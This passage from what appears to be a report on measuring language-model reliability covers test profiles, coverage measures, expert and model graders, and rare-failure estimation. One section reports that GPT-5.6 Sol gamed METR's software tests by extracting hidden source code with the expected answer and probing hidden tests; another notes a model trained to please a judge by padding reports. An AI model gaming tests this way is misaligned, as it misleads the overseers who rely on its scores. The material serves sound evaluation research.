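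Good–Turing estimates also assume that the mix of inputs stays the same. In his experiments, Böhme estimated how much of a program's code a fuzzer, which feeds the program large numbers of generated inputs, would reach if it ran for longer. After ten minutes on an image-handling program, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and a formula based on the rarely reached statements predicted 71.7% after fifteen minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had changed the way it chose inputs. Once the fuzzer's behaviour had settled, the predictions were mostly right to within a percentage point.

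Even when testers have results for every type, they may not know how common each type will be. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, present a method called HIP-LLM that makes the assumed mix explicit. They tested models on two sets of reading-comprehension questions, BoolQ and RACE-H, and then varied the share of RACE-H questions in the assumed profile. GPT-4o scored about 91% and 55%, as noted earlier, and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 about 90% and 84%. The weighted averages are:

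| Assumed share of RACE-H questions | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

The two models differ little at the first mix and by 26 points at the last. The mixes are illustrative, since nobody measured how often users ask each kind of question. But they show that uncertainty about the profile matters most when a system's performance is uneven, and performance can be more uneven on a wide task.

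A company that sells a general model is in a worse position than the hospital. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the company does not know where customers will use the model, so it cannot anticipate the hazards specific to each use. It can test against an assumed mix of uses, but each customer then has to show that its own mix is similar.

### Deciding what counts as a type

The 12% estimate also depends on how finely the hospital sorted its requests. If it had sorted them only by department, every type would have appeared many times and the estimate would be zero. If it had counted each wording as a separate type, nearly every request would have been unique and the estimate would be close to 100%.

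Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured this effect. They extended the idea of unseen types to include types seen fewer than a chosen number of times, and estimated the share of use that falls in them. One of their datasets contained 1,533 five-second windows of data from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the windows by activity gave 14 types. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. With each finer division, a larger share of the same data fell in types with too few examples.

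Pal and colleagues also sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis code and found that about 95% fell under codes that appeared fewer than five times. Dividing another set of sensor data very finely gave the same figure, which they take as a sign that such gaps are a general property of machine learning in use. The match is weak evidence for that, because almost any small dataset will reach 95% if divided finely enough. The figures also count the examples of each type without showing that a model did badly on them. Finally, the calculations used the observed frequencies instead of the Good–Turing correction, so they gave unseen types no weight.

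A useful division groups requests on which the system is about equally likely to fail, so that a few results from each type are a fair guide to the rest of that type. For the retinal tool, clinicians can reasonably start by dividing images by blur, camera and stage of disease, although the missing chest drains show that they can overlook something important. For a general writing assistant, nobody knows in advance whether failures will depend on the subject, the length of the document, the number of drugs mentioned or some detail of phrasing.

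### An average that hides whole types of task

Suppose the hospital settles on 500 types of request, all equally common, and shows with 299 clean cases that the overall failure probability is below 1%. Five of the types could still fail every time, because together they make up 1% of use. The sample would also leave about 275 types untested.

A manager who wants to hand over one type of task, such as discharge summaries, needs a bound on the failure probability for that type. To show that the average failure probability across all 500 types is below 1%, the hospital would have to check 299 outputs, which takes about 50 hours at ten minutes each. To show the same for each type separately, it would have to check 500 × 299 = 149,500 outputs. That would take about 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work for one person.

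Even this effort would not support the claim that all 500 types are below 1%. Each test has a 5% chance of passing a type that fails in exactly 1% of cases, so if every type were that bad, about 25 would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all 500 at once, the hospital could divide the 5% by 500, a standard correction that raises the requirement to 917 clean cases per type. Testing would then take 458,500 outputs and about 76,000 hours. Some good types would also fail the original test. If every type failed in only 0.1% of cases, about 129 of the 500 would have at least one failure in their first 299 cases.

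In practice, some types of request are also rarer than others. If a type makes up one request in 10,000, the hospital would need about 3 million requests to collect 299 examples. Testers can write examples themselves, but then they have to guess what staff will ask for within that type.

The hospital can reduce the work by deciding where failures matter. A bound of 10% requires only 29 clean cases and may be good enough for drafting a notice about parking. If 450 types need only that bound and 50 need the 1% bound, the total falls to 28,000 outputs and about 4,700 hours. That is still a large programme for one version of one system, and the saving depends on someone having correctly separated the harmless types from the dangerous ones.

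### The same request in different words

Most conventional programs ignore trivial differences in wording. Zhao's example is a calculator that gives the same answer for "17+25" and "17 + 25". A language model isn't guaranteed to ignore such differences, so two doctors who ask for the same letter in different words can get one good letter and one bad one.

Zhao therefore separates the demand, meaning the task the user wants done, from the inputs that express it. The failure probability for a demand is an average over those inputs, weighted by how often users write each one. Suppose doctors ask for a routine glaucoma letter in three ways:

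| How the doctor asks | Share of requests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short typed note | 70% | 1% |
| Dictated paragraph | 25% | 2% |
| Pasted table of results | 5% | 30% |

The overall rate is 0.70 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.027, or 2.7%. A tester who used only short typed notes would report 1%. Testing more short notes would make that figure more precise but no closer to 2.7%.

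Sclar and colleagues found the 76-point spread in an older, small model, LLaMA-2-13B from 2023, using prompts with a few worked examples. They also found that the choice of layout could change how models compared. Later training seems to have helped. Zhao reports that a 2024 study of three model families by Zhou and colleagues found that versions trained to follow instructions were more stable across prompts, but also less likely to decline a question and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer. Current models may be much steadier than LLaMA-2, but a hospital can't assume they are equally reliable for every way its staff write.

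Logging real requests and testing with them exactly as staff wrote them solves the problem, because the different wordings then appear as often as they do in real use. Zhao warns against adding a further allowance for wording in that case, since it would count the same variation twice. The problem arises when testers rewrite the requests in a standard form or write their own. Testers of the retinal tool can make the same mistake by leaving out blurred photographs, but a person sorting photographs can usually see the blur, whereas nobody can tell by reading two equivalent requests which one the model will get wrong.

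### Tasks with many steps

Wide tasks are often long as well. A language model that carries out a project may search records, write a draft, run a calculation and send a message, and an error in any step can spoil the result. If each step fails with probability *p*, the first step succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If the second step has the same chance whatever happened in the first, both succeed with probability (1 − *p*)², and all *k* steps succeed with probability

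(1 − *p*)ᵏ

A system that gets 99% of its steps right therefore has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report the same kind of decline for separate tasks. They define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. For the four models they tested, expected reliability was between 80% and 87% for the next task and fell sharply as the number of tasks grew. A success rate of 87% per task gives a 25% chance of ten successes in a row. The tasks were benchmark questions, each asked in a fresh session, and the method applies only to tasks that start afresh. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say that it does not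 fit work in which a system uses memory or tools and one outcome affects the next.

The formula can understate how often such work succeeds, because it gives the chance of making no error at all, while a user may care only about the final result. If the system corrects nine errors in ten, only 0.1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the chance of finishing 100 steps without one rises from 37% to 90%. Failures may also be concentrated in a few tasks. Suppose the system fails at every step of one task in 100 and makes no errors in the rest. The average failure rate per step is still 1%, but the system completes 99% of its tasks.

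It can also be too optimistic. Later steps may be harder than the ones in the test, for example because the system has more material to keep track of, in which case *p* rises as the task goes on. Recovery is also limited, because the system has to detect the error first and cannot take back a message it has already sent to a patient. If it builds on a wrong figure for 50 steps, each step may look correct when a tester checks it alone.

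The safest response is to test whole tasks, because a count of failed tasks includes the effects of recovery, spreading errors and everything else that happens between steps. To show that a 100-step task succeeds at least 99% of the time, testers need 299 complete tasks without a failure, or about 29,900 steps. Testing steps separately would take almost exactly as many steps, and the result would hold only if the steps were independent. Each whole-task trial is still much longer than a trial that consists of one short question, and it can go wrong in more ways. Zhao notes that assessors of systems that perform multi-step tasks have to look for unacceptable actions along the way, even when the final answer is correct.

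### Trying to measure coverage directly

Software engineers have long used coverage measures that do not depend on a profile. Some are structural, such as the percentage of lines of code that the tests run, and others are functional, such as whether the tests have shown that a car can brake. Researchers have tried to find equivalents for learned systems, so that testers could at least report how much they had tested.

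Combinatorial testing starts with a list of factors that might affect the result and the values each can take. Testing every combination is usually impossible, but experience with conventional software shows that interactions among a small number of factors cause nearly all failures. Testers can therefore aim to include every pair of values at least once, which is called pairwise testing. Suppose a clinic letter has three factors with two values each. There are eight combinations, but four letters are enough to include every pair:

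| Letter | Visit | Eye | New drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | Left | No |
| 2 | First | Right | Yes |
| 3 | Follow-up | Left | Yes |
| 4 | Follow-up | Right | No |

Any two values from different columns, such as "follow-up" and "yes", appear together in some row. The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with four values each have more than a million combinations, but a few dozen tests can include every pair of values.

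Testing the four letters would miss a fault that appears only when a follow-up visit concerns the right eye and involves a new drug, because that fault depends on three values together. It would also miss any fault linked to a factor that nobody listed, such as whether two patients share a name. Pairwise testing counts rare and common pairs equally, so 100% coverage cannot be converted into a failure probability.

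Sifakis explains that testers can run fewer tests by trying one case from each group of equivalent cases, assuming the others would give the same verdict. Adversarial examples break this assumption for neural networks, so a single pass for each pair is very little evidence. By the zero-failure equation, one pass is compatible with a failure probability of up to 95%.

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, examined whether pairwise coverage is related to a network's errors. They trained a network to read upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by 15 to 90 degrees. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and where it falls on a map made by another network that grouped similar images. They counted an image as covered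 if every pair of its factor values had appeared in the upright images.

| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on images not covered |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 90° | 21% | 9% |

The network did worse on images with new pairs at every angle, so the measure helped to pick out hard cases. But it would have been a poor basis for trust, because at 90 degrees the network got only 21% of the covered images right. The overall coverage figures are also mixed. As the rotation increased, a growing share of the pairs from the upright images was missing from the rotated ones, which Cody and colleagues present as a link between coverage and accuracy. But a tester would want to know what share of the pairs met in use had been missing from training, and that share stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%.

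The result also depended on choosing the right factors. When Cody and colleagues left out the position on the map, the link between coverage and error disappeared, because the loop and the amount of ink hardly change when a digit is rotated. They knew the digits would be rotated, so they added a factor that would change with rotation. The hospital would likewise need to foresee everything that could cause errors in its writing assistant's output.

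Neuron coverage is meant to avoid the need to list factors by measuring activity inside the network. A neuron is one of the network's small arithmetic units, and neuron coverage is the share of them that at least one test input activates. A neuron usually counts as activated when its output passes some threshold. The idea comes from line coverage, which is useful because a test cannot expose a faulty line of code that it never runs. The analogy is weak because many neurons contribute to each output, and a network's mistakes need not come from any one of them. A test suite could activate every neuron without producing the combination of activity behind a particular failure.

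Cody and colleagues report an argument by Li and colleagues that coverage measures for deep networks do not correlate with test error on natural inputs, meaning inputs that nobody has altered to mislead the network. Cody and colleagues say that their digit results refute this, but they measured features of the images rather than neurons, so their results do not answer the criticism of neuron coverage. High neuron coverage may show that the test inputs varied, but it is not evidence of a low failure rate. Many customers could not calculate it anyway, because the supplier does not let them see inside the model.

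### Whether a test on one task is evidence about another

The calculation for 500 types assumes that results for one type are no evidence about any other. That is probably too strict for a general model. Discharge summaries and referral letters both require the system to find the right drug in a record and copy the dose correctly. If it uses the same skill for both, a series of error-free discharge summaries is some evidence about referral letters. A shared fault, such as confusing left and right, would also show up in many types at once, which makes it easier to find.

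If the results from other types gave as much evidence about each type as 200 clean cases, the hospital would need only about 100 further cases per type to reach the 1% bound. The total would fall from 149,500 outputs to about 50,000.

HIP-LLM does this kind of borrowing by grouping tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and letting the results for one task affect the estimates for others in the same domain. A numerical setting controls how strongly they do so, and the method considers a range of values for it instead of a single one. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume that tasks in a domain are related and do not demonstrate it. In their own results, GPT-4o's scores on BoolQ and RACE-H, which they place in the same domain, differed by 36 points, so inferring one score from the other would have been badly wrong. For Sonnet 4.5 the difference was only about six points,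 so the amount of sharing may vary from model to model.

Their comparison with other methods used simulated data with a known answer, so it can't show whether real models share skills across tasks. It also shows that borrowing evidence from other tasks matters little when each task has plenty of cases. In one simulation with 100 to 1,000 cases per task, an existing method that pools evidence and a simple method that doesn't gave the same estimate of overall reliability, 57.3%, when the true value was 58.6%. Borrowing would matter most for the hospital's rare types, where there are few results to check it against.

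The hospital could test this assumption. It would set aside 100 of its 500 types at random, predict the failure rate of each from results on the other 400, then test the 100 and compare. If the predictions were much more accurate than guesses based on the overall average, the hospital would have grounds for treating results on one type as evidence about another, at least for that version of the model. It should pay particular attention to types that failed far more often than predicted, because a method can be wrong about the five types that would harm someone even if it is right about the other 95. If such underestimates were common, the hospital would have to go back to testing each dangerous type separately.

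## Judging outputs that have no single right answer

A biopsy can settle whether a breast lump is cancer, because the pathologist examines the tissue itself and does not rely on what a radiologist or a program concluded from the mammogram. When a language model drafts a report on an X-ray for the doctor who ordered it, a scan can confirm some of the statements, such as whether there is fluid around the lungs. But no examination can show whether the report as a whole is acceptable, for example whether it should have mentioned an old rib fracture or called a shadow "possible" instead of "probable" pneumonia. Software engineers use the term "oracle problem" for this lack of a dependable way to decide whether an output is right.

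Testers therefore have to build an oracle. They decide what counts as a failure, write grading rules, choose people or programs to apply them, and work out how much to trust the verdicts. Each of these choices can change the measured failure rate even when the system stays the same.

### Defining failure and grading severity

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares reports that five models wrote on the chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients at a hospital in Seoul. Three chest radiologists graded these and the original reports by radiologists without being told who or what had written each. They recorded whether a miss was understandable or unacceptable, whether it mattered clinically, and how much editing the report needed. The table gives the failure rates of the original reports and those of two of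 the models under four definitions of failure.

| What counts as a failure | Radiologists | AIRead | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unacceptable miss that matters clinically | 13.9% | 5.3% | 16.8% |
| Any miss that matters clinically | 30.3% | 20.3% | 27.9% |
| Needs more than minor revision | 25.7% | 15.5% | 28.6% |
| Needs any revision | 56.5% | 41.8% | 57.1% |

The radiologists' failure rate is 14% or 57%, depending on the definition. MedGemma, a Google model, did significantly worse than the radiologists by the definition in the top row and slightly better by the one below it, though that slight advantage could be due to chance. AIRead did best by all four definitions, but at least one author is affiliated with its maker, and a national doctors' strike had increased the radiologists' workload for part of the period. The graders could probably also guess the source of many reports,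 since the radiologists' reports had a median length of five words and MedGemma's had a median of 275.

Clear writing was a poor guide to accuracy. The graders found the language clear in 88% of the reports by another model, Lingshu, and in 78% of the radiologists' reports. Yet 43% of Lingshu's reports contained an unacceptable, clinically important miss. A rubric, the written rules that graders follow, should therefore score accuracy and style separately.

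Every patient also had a CT scan on the same day, and CT shows far more than a plain X-ray. The radiologists' reports mentioned fluid around the lungs in only 43% of the patients whose CT showed it, but the graders accepted 74% of the radiologists' reports with minor revision at most. Some of that fluid may have been invisible on the X-ray. A report can describe the X-ray well and still be wrong about the patient, so the rubric has to specify whether graders should judge a report against the X-ray or against the patient's actual condition.

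The severity of an error in a scan report depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) sorts findings into four grades, from critical to routine. Leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical omission if the doctor ordered the scan to look for a blood clot in the lungs, but it could be routine if the scan was for something else.

Graders also need to know whether to take into account that someone may catch an error later. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors graded draft notes that software had written from recordings of their consultations. They rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, so their ratings of the draft's quality didn't depend on how carefully someone would check it.

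Zhao recommends numbering versions of the rubric separately from versions of the service. Otherwise a company that broadens its definition of a serious failure could mistake the resulting rise in recorded failures for a decline in the service.

### How often experts agree

Experts are the obvious people to apply a rubric, but they often disagree. Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, tested a model that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic had built. Nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 patients without knowing whether a colleague or the model had written them. Three of the nine read each report.

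| | Radiologists' reports | Model's reports |
|---|---|---|
| At least one error of any kind | 15.4% | 20.6% |
| At least one critical error | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| At least one critical error after senior review | 1.2% | 3.1% |

Sharma and colleagues call the critical-error rates in the middle row comparable, though the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.0057).

The three reviewers corrected or added 671 sentences, and in 82% of these cases only one of them saw a problem. Even when two changed the same sentence, they did not always agree on the correction. In one report, two reviewers marked the position of a catheter tip as a critical error but corrected it differently, while the third found nothing wrong.

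Such disagreement may arise because some reviewers overlook real errors or because some object to things that are not errors. Testers should count every error that any reviewer finds in the first case, but only those that a majority confirms in the second. The three most senior radiologists reread every report in which anyone had found a critical error and decided by majority. They rejected some of the original objections, which produced the lower rates in the bottom row. This procedure could only lower the rates, because the senior radiologists did not reread the reports that had passed and so could not find critical errors that all three original reviewers had overlooked.

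The senior review also raised the ratio of the model's rate to the radiologists' rate from about 1.5 to about 2.6, although the gap between them stayed at just under two percentage points.

Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who assigned labels at random would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

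Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *TransXplainRRG* (2026), two radiologists gave the same risk label to 55% of a model's chest X-ray reports. Given how often each radiologist used each label, they would have agreed on about 35.4% of the reports by chance, so kappa was (0.55 − 0.354)/(1 − 0.354), or about 0.30.

Experts agree more about how many errors an output contains than about how many of them are serious. Corbière and colleagues used a language model to plant errors in CT reports, and two radiologists independently read each of the 300 altered reports. On a scale where 1 means the two ranked the reports by number of errors in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated, agreement was 0.69 for all errors but only 0.40 for clinically significant ones. The researchers intended every planted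 error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged only 29% of the errors they recorded to be so. Such disagreement is a problem for reliability claims, which usually concern serious failures, as they did for Zhao's billing service.

A more detailed rubric may help raters agree. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, two senior radiologists used a detailed list of error types to decide whether a report contained an error, and reached kappas of 0.78 and 0.85 at two hospitals. The list may not fully explain this high agreement, because finding errors in existing reports may be easier than judging what a draft should have said. Testers can also get high agreement easily by leaving whatever is hard to define out of the rubric.

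### Using a language model as the judge

Because a wide task can require thousands of verdicts, testers often use a judge model, a language model that grades another system's outputs. RadMatch, a judge of this kind for radiology, splits a system's draft report and a radiologist's report on the same images into single findings, matches them, and grades the differences. Fixed rules check whether matched findings agree on left or right and on normal or abnormal, while the judge model compares details such as severity and diagnosis.

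RadMatch and the radiologists agreed on the number of significant errors in the altered CT reports about as well as the radiologists agreed with one another (0.45 against 0.40). But when radiologists checked its decisions on 60 other reports, they upheld only 75 of the 100 errors it had classed as significant. RadMatch therefore ranks reports roughly as an expert would but overstates how many serious errors they contain. The ranking is good enough for comparing two models, but a claim about reliability has to rest on the error rate itself. RadMatch also treats the radiologist's report as correct, so it penalizes a draft for mentioning a real abnormality that the radiologist left out.

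A judge can agree with experts partly for reasons other than skill. *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?* (2026) reports that this agreement reflects the size of the reports and the definition of an error, as well as skill at finding medical errors. Longer reports contain more findings and more chances for error, so a judge that only counted findings could agree with experts to some extent.

Judge models also have known biases:

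- **Position.** A judge that compares two answers may change its choice when the answers swap places. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, measured a related effect by asking a model to answer "A" or "B" according to whether a solution was correct. Changing which letter meant "correct" affected the result about as much as the solution did. Asking twice with the letters swapped and averaging the two results removes most of this bias.
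- **Length.** Judges tend to favour longer answers. Corbière and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Hein and colleagues, who trained a report-writing model to please a judge called GREEN. The judge rewarded reports up to 2.5 times as long, and most of the extra text was repetition.
- **Preference for its own outputs.** A judge may give higher marks to text that it, or a closely related model, has written. Testers can measure this by having experts grade outputs from several models blind, then checking whether the judge is more generous than the experts to its own model in particular.

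Using a judge model from another developer reduces the risk of self-preference. Adding more judges has limited value because, as Zhao points out, agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias they share. In *Conceptual proposal for LLM-generated FDG PET/CT follow-up reports in melanoma*, GPT-4o's ratings of generated reports agreed perfectly with one another, while two groups of human readers reached kappas of only 0.17 and 0.37. Such consistency does not show that a judge is accurate, because one that passed every report would also be perfectly consistent.

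### Judges that change their verdicts

Many testers use a judge model over the internet, on servers shared with other customers. Zhu and Zhang examined whether such a judge gives the same verdict when it receives the same request again. They preregistered the study, fixing the methods and pass marks before collecting data. They used arithmetic problems with exact answers, so a program could check which solutions were right.

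In one part of the study, a model estimated how likely each of four solutions was to be correct. When Zhu and Zhang repeated the requests in the same session, the two rankings had a typical correlation of 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.90. In another part, a model ranked ten solutions, and Zhu and Zhang sent exactly the same requests the next day. Agreement was 0.78, below the pass mark of 0.99. Every request had arrived intact, and the records returned with the answers contained no sign of a problem.

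Updates to the model were not the main cause, since a repeat on the same day scored about the same as one on the next day (0.805 against 0.800). Shared servers process requests in batches, and batch size slightly changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic, which can change a close decision. Four providers in three jurisdictions had similar problems. Running a model on a private server with software designed to prevent the effect helped only while the server was not busy.

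The test was unusually severe because many of the solutions were almost tied in the model's estimates, and a ranking of ten changes if any two neighbours swap places. A judge that only has to decide whether a letter names the wrong eye should be more consistent. Averages can also be stable when individual verdicts are not. Over five runs, RadMatch's agreement with radiologists varied by at most 0.017. Corbière and colleagues ran RadMatch with an open model on their own computers, partly to keep the judge unchanged.

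Testers can check their own judge by having it grade the same few hundred outputs twice. Whenever a verdict changes between pass and fail, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If 4% of verdicts change, the judge's average error rate is at least 2%. Errors at that rate can badly distort the measured failure rate when only 3% of outputs are flagged as failures.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

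If testers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct the failure rate it reports. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a version of it for judge models. Here sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and specificity the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If *p* is the true failure rate, the share of outputs that the judge flags, *q*, includes both real failures and false alarms:

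*q* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 3% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The true failure rate is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%. Among 10,000 outputs, the numbers would be:

| | Real failures | Acceptable outputs | Total |
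|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 103 | 197 | 300 |
| Judge passes | 25 | 9,675 | 9,700 |
| Total | 128 | 9,872 | 10,000 |

Nearly two thirds of the flags are false alarms, for the same reason that half the patients flagged by the retinal tool in India did not have advanced disease.

The estimate depends heavily on specificity. It is 2.5% at 99% specificity and zero at 97%, because false alarms alone would then account for every flag. At 96% it is negative, which is impossible, so at least one of the inputs is wrong. Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 98%, raising sensitivity from 70% to 90% only lowers the estimate from 1.5% to 1.1%.

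Experts would have to check about 3,000 acceptable outputs to measure the judge's specificity to within half a percentage point, if it is about 98%. If experts can check that many, testers might do better without the judge. Expert verdicts on a random sample of 3,000 outputs would give the failure rate directly, to within about 0.4 points, while the corrected estimate would be off by up to about 0.6 points from the uncertainty in specificity alone.

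The correction saves work if testers can reuse the same sensitivity and specificity, for example on the next version of the system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that this is possible in principle if the judge's error rates do not change from one system to another. But a new version may make subtler mistakes that the judge misses more often. Even a single study can rely heavily on the assumption that error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. It measured the model's error rates on 164 pairs and applied them to 65,704. The specificity came from 94 of the 164 pairs. GPT-5.4 got three of those wrong, so the true value could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. The paper included this uncertainty in its confidence intervals, as any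 study that uses the correction should.

The formula is useless when a weak judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored a commercial transaction system and recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of failure. In one batch it reported a failure rate of 0%. A customer given that figure could not put any limit on the true rate without independent human verdicts.

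### Combining a few expert verdicts with many from a model

Prediction-powered inference starts from the experts' verdicts and uses the judge only to make the estimate more precise. Experts grade a random sample of the outputs, and the judge grades that sample and all the rest. In the version that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives,

estimate = experts' failure rate in the sample + *λ* × (judge's flag rate in the rest − judge's flag rate in the sample)

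The number *λ* controls how much weight the judge gets, and testers choose the value that makes the estimate most precise. When *λ* is zero, the estimate uses only the experts' verdicts.

Suppose experts grade 500 outputs and find ten failures, a rate of 2.0%. The judge from the table flags 4.0% of those 500 but 3.0% of the other 20,000. The sample has more flags than usual, and probably more failures too, so the estimate should be slightly lower. The best *λ* for this judge is about 0.34, which gives 2.0% + 0.34 × (3.0% − 4.0%), or about 1.7%.

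A harsh or lenient judge does not bias the result, because its error appears in both flag rates and cancels out. Testers don't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity in advance, but they need new expert verdicts for each system they test. How much the judge helps depends on how closely its verdicts follow the experts'. Here it makes the 500 expert verdicts about as informative as 680 would be without it. If 20% of outputs were failures instead of 1.3%, the same judge would make the 500 verdicts about as informative as 1,500. The judge saves the least expert work when failures are rare, because most of its flags are then false alarms.

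Prediction-powered inference also treats the experts' verdicts as the truth, so the estimate misses any failures they overlook, however many outputs the judge grades. The method can't settle a disagreement between two radiologists about whether an omission matters, or correct for outputs that don't represent future use.

### How a scoring rule changed the result for GPT-5.6 Sol

Even a test with automatic scoring depends on someone's definition of failure. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. It reports a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

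METR found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted work designed to reveal the hidden tests that would score it. The time horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
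| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though the model and its outputs are the same. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. A result of 270 hours is also an extrapolation, because it is far beyond the longest tasks in the test.

A company that wants working software should count cheating as failure, because there is no answer to steal when nobody has solved the task yet. Someone who wants to know what the model is capable of should be more careful with the 11.3-hour figure, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so that choice isn't neutral either. All three figures also depend on METR having noticed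 the cheating, since undetected cheating counts as success.

### Outputs that a program can check

Some open-ended work avoids most of these difficulties because a program can judge it. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker can confirm that each step follows from the rules. A theorem may have endless possible proofs, but the checker will give the same verdict on a given proof every time. Checking takes little enough computation that users can check every proof and discard the invalid ones, so they do not need to know how often the model fails.

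The checker compares the proof only with the formal statement of the theorem. If someone mistranslated the original question into that statement, the proof can be valid and still answer a different question.

Tests of computer code give weaker assurance. They cover only the inputs and qualities that someone thought to test, so they may miss a security hole or code that nobody else can maintain. Passing the tests is also good evidence only if the model could not see them or tamper with them, as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows.

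Many other tasks can be checked in part. A program can compare the drug, the dose, the eye and the follow-up date in a clinic letter with the patient's record, which covers some of the most dangerous errors. It is much harder to check by rule whether the letter left out something the family doctor needed to know. The model that Sharma and colleagues tested also fell furthest behind radiologists on omissions. Its reports had errors in existing sentences about as often as the radiologists' did (12.3% against 11.0%), but 12.7% of its reports left something out, compared with 8.0% of the radiologists'.

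## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the test

Suppose a company tests a chatbot on 10,000 queries drawn at random from future use, makes no mistakes in judging the answers, and finds no failures. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.03%. If users then send a billion queries, that bound still allows 300,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a billion, the company would have to test about 3 billion queries without a failure, three times as many as users send.

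In a billion outputs, 300,000 failures may be tolerable if they are clumsy sentences, but even one may be too many if it gives instructions that help someone make a chemical weapon. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate failure rates too low for a test of practical size to measure directly. These methods all add assumptions to the test results, either about how the worst cases get worse as use grows or about where failures occur.

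### The same query can pass and then fail

A retinal classifier normally gives the same output each time it receives the same photograph. A language model usually chooses each word at random, using probabilities it calculates, so the same query can get a safe answer once and a harmful one the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour in question. A tester can estimate this probability by sending the query many times. Three harmful answers in 1,000 give an estimate of 0.3%.

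Testing a model on one answer per request can miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models, without trying to bypass their safety training. For each request, they first took the answer each model gives when it always chooses the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 random answers.

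| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are shares of requests, so a model can have a high figure in the last column and still refuse nearly every time. Some of the increase may come from errors by the judge, a small language model. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get at least one false flag. It can't have been that unreliable on every model, because 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B got no flag. But a judge with a specificity of 98%, like the one in the earlier example, would be useless for measuring failures this rare.

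### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

A test in which every answer was safe still contains some information about risk, because some queries came closer to failing than others. Jones and colleagues use the worst of them to forecast how bad the worst query in a larger deployment will be. With 1,000 test queries, the method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query.
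2. Keep the ten highest values. About one query in 1,000 reaches the highest, and about one in 100 reaches the tenth.
3. Convert each value to a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*).
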